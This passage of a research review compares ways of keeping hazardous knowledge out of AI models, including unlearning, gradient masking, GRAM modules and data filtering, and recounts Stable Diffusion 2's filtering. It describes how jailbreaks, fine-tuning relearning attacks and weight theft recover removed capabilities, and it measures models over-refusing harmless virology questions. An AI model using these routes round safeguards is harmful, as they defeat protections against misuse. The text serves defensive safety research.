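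Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry. They were unsure that the reduction in risk would justify the loss of general ability.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model can score badly because it has lost the knowledge or because it still contains the knowledge but can't use it. Li and colleagues tested for remaining knowledge in two ways. Simple probes trained to read the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

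Dang and colleagues offer a less reassuring explanation of the second result. The search uses gradients, which show how each change to the prompt would affect the answer, and RMU makes those gradients nearly uninformative. The search can therefore fail even if the knowledge is still in the weights. Probes can also miss knowledge that is still there. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes find little in RMU models, yet people have extracted hazardous information from those models with handwritten jailbreaks.

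Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. They took a set of facts that a model had unlearned and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions, and tested it on the remaining 157. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers to those 157, so any that it got back must have been in the weights all along. They measured:

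recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the rest of the model, so most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the model. One of the question sets was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate uses raw accuracy, so guessing inflates it. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is a retained score of about 0.8.

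An attacker may not even need related facts to recover unlearned knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that further training on ordinary web text brought biology scores back to about their original level, usually within 100 steps. O'Brien and colleagues later found the same weakness in circuit breaking.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the problem to RMU acting largely along the few directions in which activations vary most, where further training easily reverses the change. The paper proposes a variant that acts only along the directions in which activations vary little.

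Other new papers also report more durable unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) tested unlearning on Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model on some of the biology material it was meant to forget. With NPO, a common unlearning method, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the retraining data. When the retraining set was enlarged to 60 samples, accuracy reached 63%, close to the original Zephyr-7B's score in the earlier studies. With the paper's own method, accuracy was still 26% after three passes. This is a clear improvement, but the attack was far smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

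Making unlearning harder to reverse can also reduce a model's general performance. *SAUL* (2026) tuned four unlearning methods until each brought Zephyr-7B down to about chance on WMDP. Three of them left the model with 53.5% to 54.2% on MMLU, while the fourth, designed to resist relearning, left it with 41.4%.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

MMLU covers so many subjects that a severe loss in one barely changes the average. Li and colleagues checked individual subjects and found that Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a hospital or a security team would need.

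Adding harmless virology to the texts that the retain loss protects is meant to preserve that knowledge, but it can make unlearning less effective. Li and colleagues collected subject-specific texts for this purpose but found that unlearning worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because text close to the hazard tended to reteach the model what they were trying to remove.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) measured this kind of damage across 100 sets of material to be forgotten. With every model and method, the damage decreased with distance from the target subject. It also depended on which set was being forgotten. For one model and method, the worst set did 2.15 times as much damage as the mildest, so a developer can't estimate the damage from unlearning weapons biology by experimenting on another subject.

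### What developers have released

The unlearned models from the WMDP project are research checkpoints, not a developer's own products. Li and colleagues altered copies of two open models and published them for other researchers to study.

OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek describe measures other than unlearning and removable modules for their products, such as filtering, refusals and screening. Anthropic says in its account of GRAM that companies now limit access to dual-use knowledge through classifiers and refusal training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning as brittle and says that frontier developers are increasingly filtering their pretraining data.

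The evidence suggests that developers rarely report unlearning. They may still have used it on some flagship models, because these disclosures cover only some releases and companies can leave things out.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted a method that would still work when a filter misses some hazardous documents. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge before training starts. In their largest model, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token afterwards. Training then handles text in three ways:

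- On text labelled hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved part learns from it.
- On text labelled safe, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

SGTM has an advantage over a filter when some hazardous text is unlabelled. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes that part too, so deleting it removes most of what the text taught. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000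 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. SGTM leaked less as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The researchers next tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

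They also measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model's predictions of biology text back to the level of an unfiltered model:

| | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Undoing RMU therefore took less than a tenth as much text as the original biology data, while undoing SGTM or the strict filter took two-thirds as much, which is close to teaching the subject again.

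SGTM probably isn't more durable than filtering, though. The SGTM model was slightly less capable overall, which by itself could slow its recovery. The researchers also compared it with a weakly filtered model, which they had stopped training early to match the SGTM model's general ability, and the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be weak against hazardous text supplied in a prompt.

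SGTM has also helped explain why unlearning damages knowledge of nearby subjects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used it to train six models on the same Wikipedia data, with biology separated from everything else to varying degrees, and applied three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, the model with the greatest separation lost about a quarter as much other knowledge under two of the methods, and about three-quarters as much under the third. Only the model differed, so shared structure must cause some of the damage. An ordinary commercial model has no such separation built in, which makes it a poor candidate for unlearning that spares other knowledge.

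*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to isolate hazardous knowledge after pretraining in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Training freezes the parts that all tokens share. Hazardous text changes only a few designated experts and the routers that choose between experts. Ordinary text trains the original experts with the designated ones switched off, so the hazardous knowledge in the original experts should fade. The developer can then remove the designated experts without pretraining the model again.

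### GRAM: one model with several switches

SGTM as tested has one removable part. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method with several, which AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Their main experiment had modules for four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised or proprietary code. Each layer of the model contains a large core block and four small modules, and adds up their outputs:

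output = core(h) + m₁·E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + m₃·E₃(h) + m₄·E₄(h)

h is the input to the block, E₁ to E₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The four modules allow 2⁴, or 16, configurations. A vetted virology laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, while the public used it with all four off.

The label on each batch of training text determines which parts of the model are updated. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, training always updates the core, and in a fifth of batches it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the core works well whether modules are on or off. Anthropic's plain-language account describes the simplest case, in which dual-use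 text never updates the core.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training at which an ordinary model, trained on all the data, predicted a subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equal, and 0.5 means the tested model is as good as the ordinary one was halfway through. Their first experiment used 26-million-parameter models and children's stories sorted by topic:

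| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

(MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly across all possible tokens when it reads the text to be forgotten.)

Much of predicting a children's story is predicting ordinary English, so even a model that had never seen the removed topic reached a ratio of 0.78. A ratio of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that the model knew 77% of the topic. GRAM matched the filtered models almost exactly before and after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect.

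The story results also show that a developer has to choose between a better general model and a cleaner removal. When the core learned from none of the restricted text, the ratio was 0.90 for general stories and 0.69 for removed topics. When it learned from all of it, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89.

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. GRAM again performed about as well as five filtered models, one trained without any of the four subjects and four trained with one each, with a fifth of their total training compute. Fine-tuning again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. With all four modules on, the GRAM model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. This supports the claim that all 16 combinations of modules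 are usable, though the main comparisons with filtering covered only five.

GRAM did better than filtering in a test on 400-million-parameter models where half of the training text had no labels. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with a filter that let all the unlabelled text through. This looks like the effect Shilov and colleagues found with unlabelled Spanish. But the researchers removed the labels without regard to content, while real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors among their open questions.

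### What the larger models show

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. With both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased. In absolute terms, though, the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones.

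Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the attack used about half a million tokens per subject regardless of model size. By the proportions Roland and colleagues give, that was roughly a fifth of the subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, so the same attack would be expected to recover a smaller share of what a larger model had missed. Roland and colleagues say that the attack represents a limited attacker, and that much more data or compute would partly restore even a filtered model.

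Each model was trained only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The training procedure for GRAM was also changed at the largest size, which made its score on the subject it kept higher than intended.

A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. The researchers trained a model on filtered data and then added each subject back with LoRA, a widely used technique that trains a small add-on without changing the original weights, so deleting an add-on removes its subject. LoRA did worse than GRAM when several add-ons were active at once, and no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. A developer with reliable labels who needs only one restricted subject may have little reason to choose GRAM.

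### Why developers have held back

The fragility of unlearning is enough to explain why it has rarely shipped in open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* warned in 2024 that unlearning often isn't robust and can harm knowledge that developers want to keep.

Collateral damage is a weaker explanation for why these methods have rarely shipped, because filtering also harms a model's knowledge of related science and some developers filter anyway. The damage matters most when the protection is also easy to remove. A developer might accept a model that is worse at virology in return for lasting protection, but probably not for protection that an attacker can remove in an afternoon.

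Fragility is a smaller problem for hosted models, whose users can't change the weights freely. Li and colleagues designed their proposal for this case, and suggested that the provider keep the original model for approved researchers. But handwritten jailbreaks have recovered knowledge from RMU models without fine-tuning. Hosted models also already have classifiers, which a provider can switch off for trusted customers, whereas unlearning requires a separate copy of the model for each level of access. In Roland and colleagues' comparison, five levels meant hosting five times as many parameters. The durability tests suggest that unlearning adds too little extra protection to justify that.

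GRAM removes much of that hosting cost and seems about as durable as filtering. Its main obstacle is the lack of proof that it works at frontier scale. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. A developer can test a classifier on a finished model, but it has to build GRAM in before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and would learn only afterwards whether the separation had worked. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also say frontier developers may prefer to avoid the complexity GRAM would add. On whether GRAM will be used in production, Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be". GRAM is also only five months old, so many of 2026's flagship models were probably already in training when it appeared.

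Like filtering, GRAM doesn't stop a model from learning from documents in the prompt. In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one participant argued that removal would still help because the attacker might have to supply millions of tokens of virology, which the developer of a hosted model could notice.

If a company using GRAM keeps the modules on its servers for trusted customers, someone who steals the complete weights also gets the hazardous knowledge. Filtering does not have this disadvantage. For an open release, the company could delete the modules first, leaving an attacker with something close to a filtered model. GRAM may therefore suit a company that hosts the full model for vetted users and releases a version without the modules to everyone else.

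## Whether filtered models can still recognise and refuse harm

Developers still want a filtered model to refuse dangerous requests about the subjects that the filter removed. A common objection to filtering is that a model that has never seen harmful material may be worse at identifying it, refusing it or helping moderators find it. Experiments on toxic language support the objection, at least in models with one to two billion parameters. In the most direct test on technical knowledge, which used medicine as a stand-in, one kind of filtering made refusal easier to teach and another made it harder. No developer is known to have measured such a loss in a released model.

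### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, after which the models complied with most harmful requests. Yet a simple probe of their internal activity distinguished harmful cybersecurity requests from harmless ones, with a score above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conversely, a filtered model might learn to refuse requests about a subject it barely understands.

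A filtered model seems more likely to recognise and refuse harmful requests about weapons than to recognise toxic language. Hateful remarks often use ordinary words, and a model has to learn from examples how tone, context and target make them hateful. Technical hazards usually involve specialised terms, so a model could learn to decline questions containing those terms without knowing the science.

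A model that doesn't recognise an insult may repeat it, but a model that knows nothing about a pathogen will mostly give a useless answer if it fails to refuse. Refusal matters more when the prompt includes a hazardous document, because a filtered model can still use the document.

### Toxicity filters in 2023

Much of the support for the objection comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023). They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently selected data. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed everything above a threshold.

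They then measured two things. To test identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and checked how well it separated new ones. To test toxic output, they had the models continue a range of prompts without any fine-tuning. For C4, a large collection of web pages, the results relative to the unfiltered model were:

| Filter | Data kept | Change in identification score | Change in toxic output |
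|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Light | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Moderate | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Strong | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Strictest | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Inverse (removes the least toxic text) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse at spotting toxicity, even after the model was trained for that task. Most of the loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard to detect. On its hardest round the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, another test, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The average drop understates the problem for moderators, who would care most about the difficult cases.

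The loss came from which text the filter removed, rather than how much. A different filter, which removed low-quality pages, discarded more than half of the same collection but raised the identification score by 1.8%. Longpre and colleagues recommended the inverse filter to anyone building a model to detect toxicity, although models trained with it also produced the most toxic output.

The moderate filter seems a reasonable trade-off for a general-purpose model, since it cut toxic output by nearly a quarter and only slightly reduced the model's ability to identify toxic text. However, these models had no refusal training, so the study could not show whether filtering makes a chatbot harder to correct later.

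### Adding toxic text before corrective training

Two studies from 2025 examined that question. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed that toxic text in pretraining could make a model easier to detoxify afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

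Their explanation concerns how a model represents ideas. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so concepts have to overlap. The researchers measured the overlap of concept *i* as:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Here each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny test model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare and therefore entangled with other concepts, suppressing it should damage those concepts too.

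To test this in the larger models, the researchers used steering, which finds directions in a model's activity associated with toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model writes. They also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. In this table, lower is better in every column, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

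| Pretraining data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
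| Clean, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before detoxification and less toxic after it. The clearest evidence comes from weak steering, which barely reduced either model's general performance. Strong steering made toxicity extremely low but greatly worsened ordinary text prediction. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and larger shares started to reverse the gain. The 4chan data helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, after which the clean model scored 39.3 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model scored 37.6.

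In a test closer to misuse, they ran an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. It succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the one trained on 4chan. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is 15 requests, or about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance.

Applying this method to weapons would be a mistake. Most people already know how to be rude, so training a model on abusive posts teaches its users nothing new, but training it on weapons papers may. Users of an open-weight release can also run the model without the steering.

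### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a way to teach a model about harm without showing it the original text. They scored web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model rewrote pages with middling scores as careful educational versions. The researchers turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into articles on the ethics of the subject, which they call moral education. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of data.

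After pretraining, each model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken refusals, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
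| Refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

(The tags mark unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model answers, a search procedure drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to a tag.)

Filtering alone made the model five points more compliant than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so never learned how to respond to them. The pages scored 0 were also a narrower sample of the web, which may have hurt the model in other ways. Straight after safety training, the models with standard pretraining and those with the full treatment both complied with almost nothing. The differences appeared only after the mathematics training, so the study mainly measures how well refusals last.

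The later rows of the table are encouraging for filtering, because the model that reached 20.0% learned to refuse even though its training data apparently covered harmful subjects only in rewritten form. A developer could remove a weapons paper and add text explaining why requests on the subject are dangerous, or add refusal conversations, which can name the subject without teaching it. Rewriting the paper itself would need more care, because the rewriting step was designed to preserve facts. That suits a page about the history of lynching, but with a laboratory protocol it would leave the hazardous information in the training data.

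### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Unlike those two studies, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filtered a technical subject, using medicine in place of weapons. Its results differ sharply between filtering methods. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence while answering ordinary requests as usual. They then tested them on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training with three random seeds.

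The model trained with token removal, which replaces medical words with placeholders, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves the medical words visible, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents did badly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

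Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to learn to refuse unfamiliar text. That is easier than judging toxicity, since toxic remarks use words that often appear in harmless contexts in the training data. This may also explain the poor result with document filtering, because the medical passages the filter misses make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart.

A further experiment partly supports the idea. Probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But when the probes had to separate neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed, they did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one.

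This limit matters for dual-use science. If a filter removed all of virology, the model might learn to refuse virology questions but struggle to tell a vaccine question from a weapons question, so the developer would have to accept many needless refusals. With a narrow filter, the model would still know the harmless neighbouring science and might tell the two apart more easily, though nobody has tested this. The experiment showed that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, but the health questions it used were harmless, so it did not show that the model can recognise danger.

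### Token Inoculation: keeping the knowledge and marking it

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) describes Token Inoculation, a method that keeps hazardous knowledge in the model so that the model can refuse more precisely. The researchers, from the AI lab of the South Korean company NAVER, applied it to finished models in two stages.

The first stage is further pretraining on 5,000 papers from the hazard-related collection released with WMDP, mixed with Wikipedia text. A program gives every sentence in the papers a hazard score:

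hazard score = cosine similarity between e(s) and (m − c)

Here e(s) is a list of numbers representing the meaning of sentence s, m is the average of these lists for sentences containing laboratory manipulation terms, and c is the average for sentences containing clinical terms. A sentence scores higher the closer it is to m. The program puts a special marker before every sentence scoring above 0.15, which was about 40% of sentences.

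In the second stage, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The training data also include ordinary questions. The provider never supplies the marker when the public uses the model, so the model refuses hazardous questions by default.

Lee and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and with RMU, the unlearning method. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the results in percent were:

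| | WMDP biology, accuracy | MMLU subjects, accuracy | Open-ended WMDP questions refused | Open-ended virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

(The MMLU column covers biology, virology and subjects outside science. The virology questions come from MMLU too.)

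The model scored 17.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because a refusal counts as a missed question. When the researchers supplied the marker themselves, it scored 80.4%, about the same as the original model, so the low score does not mean it has forgotten the material.

The RMU model answered nearly every question, usually wrongly. Wrong answers can still contain dangerous details, so three language models checked the open-ended answers for them. At least one judge found such details in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original model. Ordinary refusal training had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but it led the model to refuse almost half of the harmless virology questions. With Token Inoculation, the model still refused 30% of them.

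The researchers also tested whether knowing more makes refusal more precise. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%, and measured:

refusal selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

By this formula, the open-ended results in the table give about 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for ordinary refusal training. Across 24 training runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This moderately supports the objection. But every model in the experiment had learned biology in its original pretraining, so the experiment compares unfiltered models with different amounts of knowledge and provides little evidence about a model that never had the knowledge.

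### Why the marker needs a hosted model

Token Inoculation depends on the provider controlling the text given to the model. In a hosted service, the provider's software places the marker at the start of the model's answer, where a user can't write. When the researchers put the marker in the user's question instead, the refusal rate for hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. A provider could presumably add the marker for vetted scientists, giving them the full model without the needless refusals.

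Releasing the weights would remove the protection, because anyone who downloaded them could supply the marker or train the refusals away. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights from their threat model and say an open release would need additional defences. Anyone who stole a hosted model's weights could get at the knowledge in the same way.

### What released models show

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data for its open-weight model Llama 2, partly to make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech and partly to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups. Meta observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to reach reasonable safety. It also speculated that its light filtering was why Llama 2 did not beat other models on toxicity. This comes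 closest to evidence from a released model, but it concerns toxic language, and the paper does not measure what Llama 2 would have lost from heavier filtering.

Developers now commonly combine filtering with refusal training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining, then training a separate version of the model on safety and passing its behaviour on to the final model. The filter did not target weapons, and the developer says future filters will target individual harms.

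Released models with filtered weapons knowledge show no sign of a serious problem. Despite its CBRN filter, gpt-oss still refused the long-form questions on biological threats. Meta credits its own filter with helping Muse Spark refuse, whereas the objection predicts that filtering makes refusal harder. But both models had extensive refusal training and kept a good deal of biology knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how a model would behave if a filter had effectively removed its hazardous knowledge.

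The objection is therefore convincing for models meant to detect or moderate abuse, and for broad filters that leave a model unable to tell safe from dangerous questions within a subject. It is a much weaker reason to keep weapons protocols in an open-weight model, because users can easily remove the model's refusals. A company can also use a separate, unfiltered model on its own servers for moderation.

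Measuring how much filtering weakens a model's ability to recognise and refuse harm would not be very expensive. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models the same chat and refusal training, then compare how they handle hazardous questions, harmless virology questions and dangerous documents pasted into the prompt.

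## Stable Diffusion 2: strict image filtering and its reversal

Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator, is the clearest precedent for how users react to a strict data filter, though its filter targeted sexual imagery rather than weapons knowledge. Stability AI released the model's weights in November 2022. Users complained that it was worse than earlier versions at depicting people and celebrities and at imitating artists' styles, and within two weeks the company released version 2.1 with a much looser filter. The strict filter caused only some of the problems users complained about, and version 2.0 still produced a good deal of nudity.

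### What version 2.0 left out

Stable Diffusion generates a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The first versions were trained on unfiltered parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion images from the web. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company removed adult content from version 2.0's training data with an automatic filter made by LAION, the group behind the collection.

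Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that they "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model" (NSFW, or "not safe for work", mostly means sexual material). A model that can draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them into images of child abuse, so he thought one of the two had to be removed. Screening the output was not a real alternative. Version 1 came with a program that censored unsafe images, but Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that anyone with the code could easily switch it off.

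LAION's classifier gives each image a probability of being unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the filtering threshold as 0.1 and calls it conservative. The company trained the base model from scratch for 1.4 million steps on images that passed both this filter and a separate one for aesthetic quality.

Stability AI released version 2.1 on December 7. It raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the existing base model for another 220,000 steps, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. That is about 16% as many steps as the original training, so the company could loosen its filter without retraining from scratch.

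Stability AI named its classifier and threshold, which is more than OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta has disclosed about the weapons filters in their released models. Neither model card gives the number of images that each threshold removed.

### How a low threshold removes ordinary pictures of people

A threshold of 0.1 removes every image that the classifier considers more than 10% likely to be unsafe, and most images just above that line are probably harmless. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate (an assumption, since many classifiers are overconfident), the two thresholds would treat images like this:

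| Unsafe probability | Harmless images per 1,000 with this score | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 950 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.2 | 800 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.6 | 400 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.99 | 10 | Removed | Removed |

In the second row, the strict filter loses 800 harmless images to remove 200 unsafe ones, and the loose filter keeps all 1,000.

Most of the harmless images lost this way are pictures of people. A picture of a swimmer, a dancer or someone with bare shoulders shares some features with pornography, whereas a photograph of a cathedral should score close to zero. Similarly, a filter for weapons biology makes most of its mistakes on other biology material.

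Stability AI's own explanation in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) fits this. The company wrote that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It said the new data had greatly improved images of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. It also said the looser filter still removed adult content, but with fewer false positives.

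### Three changes that users ran together

Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, and version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own data. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called the new encoder the most relevant change in the release.

The encoder can weaken an artist's style even if all the artist's pictures remain in the image model's training data. If the encoder saw few images captioned with the artist's name, the name has little effect on its output and gives the image model little guidance. Mostaque gave this explanation in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He wrote that OpenAI's data had contained many celebrities and artists, while LAION's did not.

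Users had noticed that adding the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt no longer produced pictures like his. Many assumed that Stability AI had deleted artists' work, which Mostaque denied to The Verge. The Verge's article *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes one user as saying that the company had "nerfed the model". Another user, quoted by Creative Bloq, believed that most of the high-quality images were gone from the dataset.

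Third, users had to write prompts differently. Adding Rutkowski's name had been a popular way to get polished fantasy art on any subject, but this stopped working. Simon Willison (2022), a software developer, found that negative prompts, which list things the picture should not contain, worked very well instead. Some of the early disappointment therefore came from people still using their old prompts.

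Version 2.1 helps to separate these causes because it kept the new encoder. Stability AI reported that it rendered anatomy and hands better, gave much better results in various art styles, and worked again with many old prompts. These improvements must come from the looser filter, the extra training or both, which suggests that the strict filter had removed some useful art along with the people.

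| Complaint or claim | Likely cause | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nude images | Image filter | Company's account and outside measurements |
| Poorer pictures of people | Image filter | Company's account; improvement in 2.1 with the same encoder |
| Weaker celebrities and artists' styles | New encoder, perhaps also the filter | Mostaque's account; partial improvement in 2.1 |
| Old prompts stopped working | New encoder, perhaps also the filter | Willison's observation; partial improvement in 2.1 |
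| Stability AI deleted artists' pictures | – | Users' guess, which Mostaque denied |
| Stability AI feared lawsuits over artists and celebrities | – | Guess; Mostaque did not answer The Verge's question |

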